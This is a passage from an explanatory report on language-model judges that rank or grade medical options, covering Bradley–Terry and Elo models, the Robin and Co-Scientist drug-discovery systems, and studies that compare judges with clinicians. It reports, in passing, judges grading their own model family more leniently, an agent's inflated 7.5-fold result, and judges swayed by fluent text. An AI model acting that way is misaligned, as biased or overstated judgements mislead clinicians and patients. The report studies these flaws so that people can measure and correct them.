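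new *s(i)* = total wins of *i* ÷ Σ ( *n(i, j)* ÷ (*s(i)* + *s(j)*) )

Here *n(i, j)* is the number of times options *i* and *j* were compared, and the sum runs over every option compared with *i*. Surveillance has 44 wins, radiotherapy 30 and surgery 16. Their strengths, in that order, are 2.75 : 1.88 : 1 after one round, 3.5 : 2.0 : 1 after two and 3.8 : 2.0 : 1 after three. They settle at 4 : 2 : 1, and further updates don't change them. For surveillance, the update gives 44 ÷ (30/6 + 30/5) = 44 ÷ 11 = 4.

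When the judge has compared every pair equally often, as here, counting wins is simpler and gives the same order. The model is useful when some pairs are missing. If the judge had never compared surveillance with surgery, the other two results would still imply a ratio of 4 to 1. In the model, an option also gains less from beating weak options than from beating strong ones.

#### Elo ratings

Leaderboards often convert strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, so doubling the strength adds about 120 points. If surgery is rated 0, radiotherapy is rated 120 and surveillance 241.

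Chess federations use Elo ratings, adjusting both players' ratings after each game instead of refitting all past results at once. The winner gains more if the win was unexpected, so the order of the games affects the ratings. If two options start at 1,200 and each beats the other once, a common setting leaves the winner of the second game about three points ahead. *Ranking Unraveled* lists inconsistent rankings among the problems of using Elo to compare language models. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once avoids this dependence on order.

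#### What a strength means

A strength measures how reliably the judge picks an option, not how much better the option is. If surveillance has a tiny advantage that the judge detects every time, it wins 30 comparisons out of 30. No finite strength then fits best, because raising surveillance's strength always makes the results slightly more probable. A judge at temperature 0 will often produce such one-sided results. Software can still estimate finite strengths by adding a prior, a mild assumption that strengths are not extremely far apart, but the size of the estimated gap then depends partly on that assumption.

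The doctor can use the judge's probabilities instead of counting verdicts. If the judge gives a probability of 0.7 that surveillance is better than surgery, surveillance gets 0.7 of a win and surgery gets 0.3. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that these fractional wins gave more accurate estimates than whole wins.

### What a single ranking can hide

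Suppose that surveillance beats radiotherapy 20–10, radiotherapy beats surgery 20–10, and surgery beats surveillance 20–10. Each treatment has won 30 of its 60 comparisons, so the fit gives all three the same strength. A judge that split every pair 15–15 because it couldn't tell the treatments apart would produce the same strengths. A doctor who saw only the strengths would conclude that the treatments were equally good, even though the judge's preferences contradict one another.

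The raw results contradict the fitted model, which predicts 15–15 for every pair. If the model were right, chance would produce three results this far from 15–15 less than 0.2% of the time. Software that fits the model should report such a mismatch along with the ranking.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues measured how often judges' preferences are inconsistent in this way, using answers from three chatbots to the same prompt. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4% of prompts when the chatbots were far apart in quality and 8.5% when they were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21–23% of prompts, however far apart the chatbots were. Both judges are now old, and current ones may do better. When the researchers averaged the preferences over all the prompts, no cycles remained among the 20 chatbots. A doctor ranking treatments for one man can't average in this way, because the man's case is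 equivalent to a single prompt. The treatments are also close in merit.

Comparing each treatment only with standard care would require fewer model calls, but it would hide any cycles, where the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It would also make the ranking depend on the choice of baseline, as Xu, Ruis and colleagues found with chatbots. When they instead compared every pair of chatbots and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the ranking's Kendall correlation with a leaderboard based on human votes rose from 0.82 to 0.86.

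A ranking that pools several people's preferences can also hide a minority's strong preference for an option. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) constructs two populations that rank six options, *a* to *f*. In one, 60% rank them from *a* to *f* and 40% rank them in reverse. In the other, everyone puts *f* fourth. Every pairwise result is the same in both populations, so the model gives the same ranking, with *f* last. If a hospital fitted one ranking to comparisons from many patients, the treatment ranked last could be the first choice of 40% of them or of none.

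### Choosing which pairs to compare

*N* options make *N*(*N* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 25 options make 300 pairs. Comparing each pair 30 times, as in the example, would take 9,000 calls to the judge.

Longer lists also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it errs on each comparison with probability ε, the truly best option wins all its comparisons in both orders with probability (1 − ε)^(2(*N* − 1)). Li estimated an error rate of 13% for a small ChatGPT model comparing short poems. At that rate, the best of 3 options wins every comparison 57% of the time, the best of 10 only 8%, and the best of 25 about 0.1%. The best option can lose a few comparisons and still come first, so these figures overstate the risk to the ranking, but they show why one run through a long list isn't enough.

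The judge doesn't need to compare every pair, as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the options. If it compared surgery only with radiotherapy, and surveillance only with brachytherapy, no statistical model could rank all four from those results.

Random pairs work, but choosing each pair based on earlier results usually gives more information. If surveillance has beaten nearly every other option and surgery has lost to nearly every other option, comparing the two again adds less than comparing two options with similar records. Xu, Ruis and colleagues adapted this idea from Swiss chess tournaments, which match players with similar scores. To place a new chatbot on a leaderboard of 20, their method compares it with five others instead of 19, with nearly identical results. *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026) tested the idea on about 300 people who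 had compared every pair of the publication venues they selected. Rankings based on pairs chosen by an algorithm approached the final ranking sooner than those based on random pairs, and better predicted the remaining comparisons.

A doctor usually cares most about the top few options, so she could stop comparing options that clearly won't rank among them. She should be cautious, because one or two mistaken verdicts early on could eliminate a good treatment.

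### Ties and margins of error

A judge that must name a winner will do so even when it finds no difference. Allowing ties avoids this, and the usual method counts a tie as half a win for each side. In a small part of Sood's data, where two systems had answered the same prompt, GPT-4.1-nano gave both answers the same score in 47% of 49 pairs. The rate was 86% when one system was a copy of the other, and 10% when one was deliberately unhelpful. Ties are therefore informative, but counting them as half-wins discards some of that information, since 30 ties and a 15–15 split give the same estimated strengths. The doctor should see the number of ties as well as the ranking.

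She also needs to know how certain the ranking is. In the first example, surveillance leads radiotherapy by 120 Elo points. If the 90 comparisons are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from about 10 to 231 points. This means the judge's long-run rate of preferring surveillance to radiotherapy could be from 51% to 79%, so 90 comparisons are barely enough to separate first place from second. Surveillance's lead over surgery is more certain, at 241 points with an interval from about 121 to 360. Halving the width of these intervals would take four times as many comparisons.

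The intervals cover only the variation in this judge's answers. If the judge consistently overrates surveillance, more calls will narrow the interval around the wrong value. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) warn that more data can make a ranking "more confidently wrong". They simulated juries whose members differed in reliability and fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which treats all judges alike. As the number of comparisons grew, the model's 95% intervals contained the true strengths less often.

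### Allowing for unequal judges and for order

Xu, Tan and colleagues correct for this by giving each judge *k* a reliability, γ(*k*), which the software estimates together with the strengths:

P(judge *k* prefers *i* to *j*) = *s(i)*^γ(*k*) ÷ ( *s(i)*^γ(*k*) + *s(j)*^γ(*k*) )

If one treatment is twice as strong as another, a judge with γ = 1 prefers the stronger one 67% of the time, as in the ordinary model. A judge with γ = 2 prefers it 80% of the time, one with γ = 0.5 prefers it 59% of the time, and one with γ near 0 chooses almost at random. The new model gives less weight to judges that distinguish poorly between options. In the simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true strengths about 95% of the time. On several sets of chatbot answers, its rankings also agreed better with human preferences than the ordinary model's did.

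The method is attractive in medicine because it does not need correct answers, which are scarce there. But without them, it can estimate a judge's reliability only from how consistently that judge's verdicts follow the ranking inferred from all the judges' verdicts. If most of the judges are biased towards surgery, those that apply the bias most consistently will appear the most reliable.

A similar term can allow for position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an option because of its place in the prompt. This bias can distort the size of a lead even if each pair runs equally often in both orders. Suppose surveillance's 20 wins over radiotherapy consist of 14 out of 15 when it is listed first and 6 out of 15 when it is listed second. The pooled odds in its favour are 2 to 1, but a model that accounts for position estimates the underlying odds at about 3 to 1. Position terms can be hard to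 estimate. Li fitted one to verdicts from six language models and found that the procedure did not always converge and that many estimates were at the edge of the permitted range. Reporting the results for each order separately is simpler, and it shows the doctor that the judge changed its verdict when the treatments changed places.

### Pairwise ranking against direct judging

In *Correct Looks Better* (ICML, 2026), Remeli and Hardt tested whether these rankings are right. They ranked between 10 and 27 language models on five benchmarks with known answers, covering subjects such as mathematics and science. They ranked the models once by the share of questions each got right, and once by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to a judge's pairwise comparisons of their replies. The judge did not see the correct answers. The two rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall correlation above 0.79 across the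 benchmarks. On four of the five, they ordered only 6–9% of model pairs differently.

The judges also marked single replies as correct or incorrect, and those marks gave a second ranking of the models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a judge that was good at answering the questions itself ranked the models about equally well with either method. With a weak judge, the distance from the true ranking was 38.2% using single marks and 20% using pairwise comparison. A doctor rarely knows whether her judge is weak on a given case, so this is a good argument for pairwise comparison.

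The evidence is less reassuring when all the treatments are defensible. Remeli and Hardt found that the judges relied on superficial cues when both replies were right or both were wrong, which was the case in about 60% of the pairs. Repetitive text in the replies could change how often a judge preferred one of them from 81% to 29%. This effect disappeared when only one reply was correct. The overall rankings held up because they combined many questions, and because the superficial cues carried some information about which model was better. A doctor comparing three reasonable treatments for one patient has neither safeguard, so a judge might prefer the treatment with the more fluent description.

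Levtsov and Ustalov, in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, found that ordinary scores gave more reliable overall rankings than pairwise comparisons, but could underrate strong models that made rare, serious errors. That may be unfair to a chatbot, but a rare and serious harm may be exactly what should count against a treatment, and recording only wins can hide it.

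### Robin's ranking of drugs for an eye disease

Drug researchers have used a ranking of this kind in laboratory research. FutureHouse, a research organisation, built Robin, a system of language-model agents that looks for existing drugs that might treat another disease. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe testing the system on dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness with few treatments.

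Robin first proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with a laboratory test, and a judge compared the proposals in pairs. The winning proposal was to help cells at the back of the eye, the retinal pigment epithelium, engulf and clear debris (phagocytosis). Robin then reviewed about 400 papers, proposed 30 drugs and wrote a report on each.

The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared these reports on scientific rationale, pharmacology and the methods of the supporting studies. Thirty drugs make 435 pairs, but Robin compares every pair only when a list has 25 items or fewer. It therefore drew 300 pairs at random, about 20 comparisons per drug, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the judge's verdicts.

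Experts compared pairs of Robin's drug proposals, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used their choices to write the prompt that gave the judge its criteria. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, compared with 3.3 for ten drugs picked at random. When shown the same pair again, the judge repeated its choice 88% of the time. The experts repeated theirs 61% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

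The experts are so inconsistent that they are an unreliable standard for a judge. The prompt was also meant to reproduce their preferences, so the overlap of 7.25 mainly shows that it succeeded. Neither the overlap nor the judge's consistency is evidence about whether those preferences pick out drugs that help patients.

#### From the list to the laboratory

Human researchers chose which drugs to test, taking the top five candidates, one of them a combination of two drugs, according to Ghareeb and colleagues. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), FutureHouse's own announcement, gives the number in the first round as ten. The one that worked was Y-27632, a research compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin's literature search had found an earlier paper showing that the compound improved phagocytosis in retinal cells. Robin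 used the results to propose further drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

Robin's data-analysis agent calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold over cells that received only the solvent. Human analysts put the increase at 1.75-fold. Their analysis had one extra step, a background correction. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the background as minimal, so the correction doesn't explain a fourfold difference.

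*Nature* published the study on 19 May 2026 with a much lower figure from Robin, which Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026) quotes as 1.89-fold. The human estimate remained 1.75-fold, according to *Put the Lab in the Loop*, so the two analyses now roughly agree. Both versions support the claim that ripasudil had an effect, but anyone who relied on the 2025 preprint's headline figure would have greatly overestimated it. Another reason for people to repeat the agent's analyses is that it scored 47.9% on biostatistics tasks and 15.3% on bioinformatics tasks, according to ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026).

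The experiment showed that retinal cells in a dish engulfed more fluorescent beads after an hour's exposure to ripasudil. The researchers used beads because they were easier to get than the fragments of light-sensing cells that Robin had suggested. The published version adds tests in primary human retinal cells and a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' internal clock. Cell tests can show that a drug affects a mechanism, but not that a safe dose would reach the right cells in a living eye or that better phagocytosis would preserve anyone's sight. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the researchers call for preclinical tests and clinical trials.

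The tests are even weaker evidence for the ranking. To check it, the researchers would have had to test drugs from both the top and the bottom of the list. They did not set out to do that, so the drug ranked 30th might have worked as well as the one ranked fourth.

Robin's clearest advantage is speed. Its team estimates that it cuts the intellectual work of one discovery cycle from roughly 900 human hours to less than two, according to Clinical Laboratory International. A rough ranking is useful at that speed, because if a useless drug ranks near the top, researchers lose some laboratory time and learn from the experiment that it doesn't work. The prostate doctor cannot check a ranking by trying three treatments on a dish of cells to see which one suits her patient.

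### Co-Scientist's running tournament

*Nature* published papers on Google's Co-Scientist and Robin on the same day. Robin lists drugs and then ranks them, while Co-Scientist uses ranking to develop its ideas. Some of its agents propose hypotheses and others criticise them, while a ranking agent compares the hypotheses with one another and keeps Elo ratings. Another agent combines and improves the leading ideas (PsyPost, *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*). Google DeepMind (2026) calls this an "idea tournament" and notes that the system adds new knowledge as it runs.

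Elo suits a tournament in which new ideas keep arriving, because the system can rate a new idea after a few matches without refitting all the ratings. But the ratings are relative to the other ideas and to the judge. If the system keeps revising its ideas to win comparisons, only evidence from outside the tournament can show whether any rise in their ratings comes from better science or more persuasive descriptions.

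For Co-Scientist, that evidence also comes mainly from laboratory experiments. In a search for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer, it suggested KIRA6, a compound that researchers had not tested against the disease. In cell tests, KIRA6 killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy cells, according to Clinical Laboratory International. Google's researchers and their partners also used the system to look for drugs for liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver) and published that work in *Advanced Science*.

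In a commentary on both *Nature* papers, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine observed that the successful hypotheses mostly recombined facts already in the literature. Robin's developers were similarly restrained about ripasudil, telling The Scientist that it was promising but not a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously original move by the Go program AlphaGo.

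## How well judges agree with clinicians on medical answers

The prostate doctor can't test by experiment whether a judge has ranked three treatments correctly for her patient, but she can look at research that compares judges with clinicians. In most of these studies, the judge grades answers that another model wrote. Grading answers differs from ranking treatments, but the studies show which medical judgments a language model makes reliably.

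### The evidence as a whole

Li, Li and colleagues reviewed 134 healthcare studies published up to February 2026. Of these, 54 were on clinical decision support, while 28 dealt mainly with clinical documents, 24 with answers to medical questions and 22 with communication, mostly with patients. The decision-support studies were largely about diagnosis and screening (19) or mental health (18). Researchers used OpenAI's models as judges in 90 of the studies. Nearly all relied on prompting, and only 10 fine-tuned a judge for its task.

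The reviewers noted whether each study had compared its judge with human experts, but they don't report the total. They summarise three measures of agreement:

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases on which judge and experts agree | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation between scores | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

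These figures come from at most 36 studies, and fewer if any study appears twice. Teams whose judge agreed poorly with experts may also have been less likely to publish. The reviewers conclude that judges often agree moderately to strongly with experts, that reliability varies widely between tasks, and that judges should complement expert review rather than replace it.

A median is little help to a doctor who needs a model for a specific task, because the same model can do well on one task and badly on another. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.88 when it assessed the quality of medical images, but its scores for counselling replies correlated with experts' scores at only 0.48. Agreement can also drop when the material is altered, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked a set of medical concepts and 0.24 on altered versions.

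### Patients' questions about surgery

Language models work well as judges on narrow tasks with clear rules. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested one at the Mayo Clinic, where a chatbot answers patients' questions about preparing for and recovering from surgery. Two physicians classified each of 1,285 exchanges with 112 patients, discussing any disagreements and calling in a third physician when necessary. The judge, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified the same exchanges.

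The judge's prompt is a short decision tree. The judge first decides whether the question falls within the chatbot's scope. If it does, the judge decides whether the answer was accurate, relevant and safe, and if it doesn't, whether the chatbot properly declined or redirected the patient. Each path ends in one of four labels. The judge also receives approved clinical guidance to check the answer against. The researchers refined the prompt on 132 questions that physicians had made up, then left it unchanged for the real patients.

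The judge and the physicians chose the same label for 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. When the researchers reduced the four labels to "correct" and "incorrect", the judge wrongly rejected 50 of the 928 responses physicians had accepted. For half of those 50, the reason it gave was that the answer wasn't specific enough, for instance about timing. It also accepted 35 of the 357 responses physicians had found incorrect, or about one in ten.

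These errors largely cancel out in the totals. The chatbot handled 72.2% of exchanges correctly by the physicians' labels and 71.1% by the judge's. The judge would therefore be good for tracking the chatbot's overall performance, but not reliable enough to ensure that no wrong answer reaches a patient.

The result comes from one health system and one chatbot. The chatbot and the judge run on the same model, so they may make the same mistakes. The analysis treats all 1,285 exchanges as independent, so the confidence intervals are too narrow if exchanges with the same patient resemble one another.

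### A jury for hospital diagnoses

In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, using 300 cases from South African public hospitals. Panels of two specialists studied each case and agreed on a diagnosis. They then scored 330 other diagnoses of these patients, 300 from language models and 30 from the doctors on the ward. The panels gave 1 to 5 points for the main diagnosis, the list of alternative diagnoses, the reasoning, and how safe the patient would be if treated on that basis.

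Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 formed a jury. Each model scored the same diagnoses, using the panel's own diagnosis and reasoning as the reference, and the researchers averaged the three scores. The jury's averages were 0.9 to 1.3 points below the panels', and it rarely gave a 5. It matched the panels' ranking better than their exact scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.68 for the main diagnosis and 0.52 for safety.

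A consistent gap like this is easy to correct. The researchers used isotonic regression, which estimates from past cases the score the panels tended to give for each score a judge gave. The only constraint is that a higher raw score can never become a lower corrected one. On cases not used for fitting, the average gap disappeared, and the typical error on the main diagnosis fell from 1.4 points to 1.0. The correction barely changed the jury's rank correlations with the panels, as expected, since it keeps each judge's scores in order.

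The jury also ranked eight sources of diagnoses much as the panels did. The Kendall correlation was 0.78 before the correction and 0.82 after it, so the jury and the panels put about nine in ten pairs of sources in the same order. But each source's position averages its results over many patients, so this agreement is weak evidence of how well the jury would order three options for one patient.

#### Comparing the jury with a second panel

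Other specialists re-scored 30 of the diagnoses, using the same information as the jury. Their scores for the main diagnosis correlated only 0.40 with the original panels' scores. On the same 30 diagnoses, the jury usually followed the original panels' order more closely than the second specialists did. Thirty cases is a very small sample, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.07 to 0.67.

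Among the diagnoses that the original panel considered dangerous, the jury scored 4.2% at least three points safer than the original panel had, and the second panel did so for 16.7%. This is the study's most striking comparison, but also its weakest, because the second panel's sample included only two of the diagnoses that anyone misjudged in this way. Its rate therefore reflects one or two errors.

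Eight dangerous diagnoses misled at least one of the jury's three models. The jury could outvote a single mistaken model, but five of the eight diagnoses misled a majority. In one of these cases, the jury's prompt omitted the patient's age, which the panel had considered because a stroke in a young person calls for different management. In another, the panel wrongly marked a diagnosis down for omitting tuberculosis, which was on the list, so the statistics counted the models' correct verdict as a severe error.

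### German exam questions

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) draws on much more human grading. Its benchmark, MedQADE, contains 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Five language models answered every question, producing 19,000 answers. Ten physicians each graded the answers to the same 200 questions. For the other 3,600, two physicians graded each set of answers, and the tenth physician settled disagreements. Nine language models then graded all the answers under the same instructions. Both the physicians and the models could see a reference answer.

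Pairs of physicians agreed on 84% of answers on average, with a kappa of 0.612. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the consensus of all ten physicians. These two kappas are not directly comparable, because a consensus evens out individual slips and almost any competent grader agrees with it more than with one colleague. In a fairer comparison, each physician was compared with the consensus of the other nine, and the average kappa was 0.709, slightly above the judge's.

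The other judges scored lower, from 0.616 for GPT-5.4 Mini down to 0.327 for the small open model Gemma 3 4B. Combining judges hardly helped. The best five-model jury scored 0.6947, against 0.6936 for Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though the researchers chose that jury using the same 200 questions they tested it on.

#### Judges grading their own family

Five of the nine judges had also written answers. Four of the five marked their own answers correct more often than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers correct about 4 points less often. Judges were also more lenient towards a different model from their own family in five of six comparisons, by 4 to 12 points. Gaps of that size could change a ranking, because the physicians' grades put Gemini 2.5 Flash (66.0% correct) only 9.4 points ahead of GPT-5 Nano (56.6%).

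Rouillard and colleagues found no similar effect. Their jury members scored diagnoses from their own company's models at most 0.04 points higher on the five-point scale, a difference that chance could explain. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because only the South African analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was overall. The German comparison held the answers fixed, but a judge that gave high scores to every model would still appear to favor itself.

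#### Judges that never pass

Graders could also abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. Physicians abstained more often as questions got harder, with the median rate rising from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine model judges abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer, and the two that agreed best with the physicians, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained in 19,000 verdicts each. The two smallest models abstained on 4% and 6% of answers, but their rates varied little with difficulty.

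Because the judges so rarely decline to answer, a hospital can't expect them to hand over difficult cases just because the prompt allows it. The low rates don't prove overconfidence, since a model with broad medical knowledge may have less reason than a neurologist to skip a question about skin disease. Li, Li and colleagues suggest sending cases to human review when judges disagree, which doesn't depend on a model reporting that it is unsure.

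### Health workers' questions in Rwanda

The least favourable results come from Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used 524 questions in which Rwandan community health workers simulated requests for clinical advice. Language models and local clinicians gave about 3,000 responses to these questions. Six doctors from a district hospital scored the responses from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including medical accuracy, possible harm, local context and demographic bias. Two doctors scored each response and discussed any scores that differed by more than a point.

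Five models scored the same responses. Before the analysis, the researchers decided to call a judge equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs with 95% probability. Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard on 4 of the 11 criteria, MedGemma on 3, GPT-5 on 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1 and GPT-OSS on none. GPT-5 was too harsh on 8 criteria and Gemini too lenient on 8. A jury whose weights the researchers had fitted to the doctors' scores met the standard on 5 criteria, and a jury with equal weights met it on 1.

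This test compares average scores, so a judge could fail it and still rank the answers correctly, as the South African jury did before its correction. But the Rwandan study also measured agreement on individual responses, which was low. The average kappa was 0.53 between two models, 0.32 between two doctors and 0.22 between a model and a doctor. The models' agreement with one another therefore did not show that they agreed with the doctors.

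The language-model judges failed most clearly at detecting demographic bias. Virtually all of them gave every response a perfect score for avoiding it, while the local doctors saw bias in some. Calibration can't fix this, because when a judge gives every answer a 5, no formula can identify which answers deserved less.

The argument for still using judges is that they cost much less than doctors. Even Claude, the most expensive judge, cost about 12 cents per response, compared with $9.17 for a doctor. At that price, a health service could screen every answer for gross errors and reserve doctors' time for the criteria on which the judges fail.

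### What separates the good results from the poor ones

The difference is partly due to what the judge has to assess. Genovese and colleagues had five open models grade 1,080 answers to patients' questions. Three experts labelled each answer, and the researchers took the median label as correct.

| Criterion | Judges' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grammar | 99.0% |
| Agreement with scientific consensus | 97.6% |
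| Bias | 96.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate content | 95.4% |
| Likelihood of harm | 78.6% |
| Extent of harm | 70.0% |
| Missing content | 68.2% |
| Empathy | 48.6% |

A judge can check grammar or a stated fact against the text it is given. To judge harm, it has to predict what a patient would do with the answer and how much harm could result. How empathetic an answer seems depends on the reader. Which criteria judges handle best can vary, though. In Rwanda, judges were better at identifying missing information than irrelevant information.

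The 96.6% for bias and the Rwandan result may reflect the same behaviour, although they seem to conflict. Most answers in the experiment fell into the harmless category on most criteria. If hardly any answers are biased, a judge that never reports bias will be right nearly every time.

Explicit rubrics improve agreement with human raters, even on subjective criteria. In a study of online psychotherapy that Genovese and colleagues also describe, detailed scoring guidelines raised the models' average correlation with human ratings by about 24%, and raised GPT-4's correlation on whether counsellor and client liked each other by 76%. The Mayo judge had definitions, worked examples and rules for borderline cases, while the Rwandan judges had four sample ratings and broad questions, such as how severe the harm could be. Williams and colleagues contrast their result with GPT-4.1's success on HealthBench,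 whose yes-or-no criteria leave less room for a judge to be harsh or lenient than a five-point scale does.

Agreement also seems to depend on whether the judge has something to compare the answer with. The German judges had a reference answer, the South African jury had the specialists' diagnosis, and the Mayo judge had approved guidance. The Rwandan judges had none of these. The prostate doctor has no reference ranking to supply, so her task resembles the Rwandan one in that respect.

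Agreement also depends on the language and on which model wrote the answers. In Kinyarwanda, MedGemma's scores were 0.24 points further from the doctors' than in English, and GPT-5's were 0.12 points further, but GPT-OSS's were closer. Working in French, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges the Judge?* that agreement with experts varied substantially with the model that had written the answers. A judge that passes a test on one chatbot's answers may therefore fail if the hospital switches to another chatbot. The researchers reduced this variation in a small judge by training it on just 184 examples.

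These studies differ in too many ways to show how much each factor contributes. Li, Li and colleagues know of no large controlled comparison that varies the judge's design while keeping the clinical task the same. Many of the judges are models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a newer model would still need the relevant facts, and the South African prompt did not include the patient's age.

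### What agreement with physicians can show

Agreement with physicians can't measure accuracy any more precisely than the physicians' own accuracy allows. Suppose every physician grades an answer correctly with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. Two physicians then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agreement) = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

The German physicians' 84% agreement would imply that *a* is about 0.91. A flawless judge would then agree with any one physician only about 91% of the time, and the other 9% would look like the judge's errors. Taking a majority vote among several physicians helps if their mistakes are independent. If they all learned the same outdated rule, the majority will be wrong too, and a judge that gives the right answer will be marked wrong.

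Disagreement also isn't always a mistake, since two careful doctors can reasonably differ about how much harm is likely. A judge's agreement rate therefore depends heavily on the reference it is compared with. In one study that Li, Li and colleagues cite, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Philipp and colleagues had to exclude 2% of answers because no majority emerged. A benchmark that excluded more would hide this disagreement and make its judges look better than they are, since only the easy items would remain.

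Human reference scores can also be biased. The Rwandan doctors' odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as high for clinicians' answers as for models' answers. The clinicians' answers may have been better, or the doctors may have recognised and preferred their own style. Williams and colleagues accept that a model could disagree with the doctors because it is closer to the truth, and that they can't tell from their study when this happens.

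#### Rare and dangerous errors

A high overall figure can also hide the errors that matter most, because agreement and kappa both give a missed overdose the same weight as a missed spelling error. In a set of 1,000 answers, 200 might be wrong, and 10 of those dangerous. A judge that passes all 10 dangerous answers and grades the other 990 correctly would have 99% agreement and a kappa of 0.97.

In the Mayo study, Collaco and colleagues sorted the judge's 50 false alarms by cause, but not the 35 wrong responses it passed. Those responses might be vague replies about bruising or failures to send a patient to hospital, and the kappa of 0.852 would be the same either way.

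### Validating a judge for one use

A hospital that wants to rely on a judge should test it on the same task, language and kinds of patients it will be used for. The test needs a sample of real cases that several clinicians have labeled independently. The hospital should keep those labels even if the clinicians later reach a consensus, because the original disagreements show how hard the task is. Williams and colleagues didn't record how scores changed in discussion, so they can't say how much their doctors disagreed at first. The hospital should also settle on the prompt before the test, as the Mayo team did. If it adjusts the prompt until the judge agrees with the clinicians' labels, it needs to test the final prompt on a fresh sample.

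The sample needs to include many more dangerous cases than a random sample would. If a judge catches all 30 dangerous answers in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 dangerous answers with none missed. The hospital can collect such cases from incident reports or have clinicians write them, and it should report the miss rate separately from overall agreement.

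Results should also be reported separately for each criterion, because an average can hide a failure on one of them. A judge that passes on factual accuracy but fails on harm can still check facts while a clinician assesses harm. If a judge's only fault on a criterion is that it is consistently too strict or too lenient, the labelled sample can be used to correct its scores.

The hospital can decide whether the judge may replace an annotator by extending Philipp and colleagues' comparison. It leaves out one clinician, forms a consensus from the rest, and measures how well the judge and the omitted clinician each match it. It repeats this for every clinician. Using the same consensus for the judge and the clinician matters because the German study compared its judges with ten physicians but each physician with only nine.

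The hospital must also decide in advance how much worse than a clinician it will allow the judge to be. Gemini 3 Flash's kappa is 0.694, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.619 to 0.754. If the physicians' kappa of 0.709 is treated as exact, the judge passes when the hospital allows a gap of 0.10, because its whole interval lies above 0.609. It fails when the hospital allows only 0.05, because its true kappa could be below 0.659. The study reports that the judge's and physicians' intervals overlap, but overlap alone doesn't show that the judge is as good as a physician.

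Collaco and colleagues cite a jury of language models that passed a test of this kind on clinical summaries. Its kappa against a panel of physicians was about 0.81, statistically no worse than a single human evaluator's. This result supports using the jury as one member of a panel, but not replacing the panel, because the physicians' judgments were the standard the jury was measured against.

A judge that passes a test on stored cases may still perform differently in a working clinic. Li, Li and colleagues recommend a silent trial, in which the judge scores real cases as they arrive but clinicians don't see the scores and care doesn't change. The hospital can then compare the scores with clinicians' decisions and learn, for example, how often records lack a fact needed for scoring. It should repeat the check whenever the model, the prompt or the relevant guideline changes.

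## How well models rank treatment options

A few studies have models rank or rate a patient's options, and the results depend heavily on which order the researchers treat as correct. Clinicians' decisions in a silent trial are one possible standard, but some of those decisions will be wrong.

### What a ranking can be checked against

Most researchers compare the model's ranking with expert consensus. Suppose six of ten specialists would put surgery first for a man with prostate cancer, and four would put surveillance first. If the reference records only the majority's choice, a model that puts surveillance first is counted as wrong. Recording the votes as well would let the hospital see that four of the ten specialists agreed with the model.

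Experts who work from written notes can also miss what the notes leave out. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians who examined and treated the same patients then assessed the plans without knowing which ones the health workers had written with the model's help. Academic physicians later reviewed some of the notes, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. Test results depend less on opinion, but they show only whether a patient has a disease, not which treatment is suitable.

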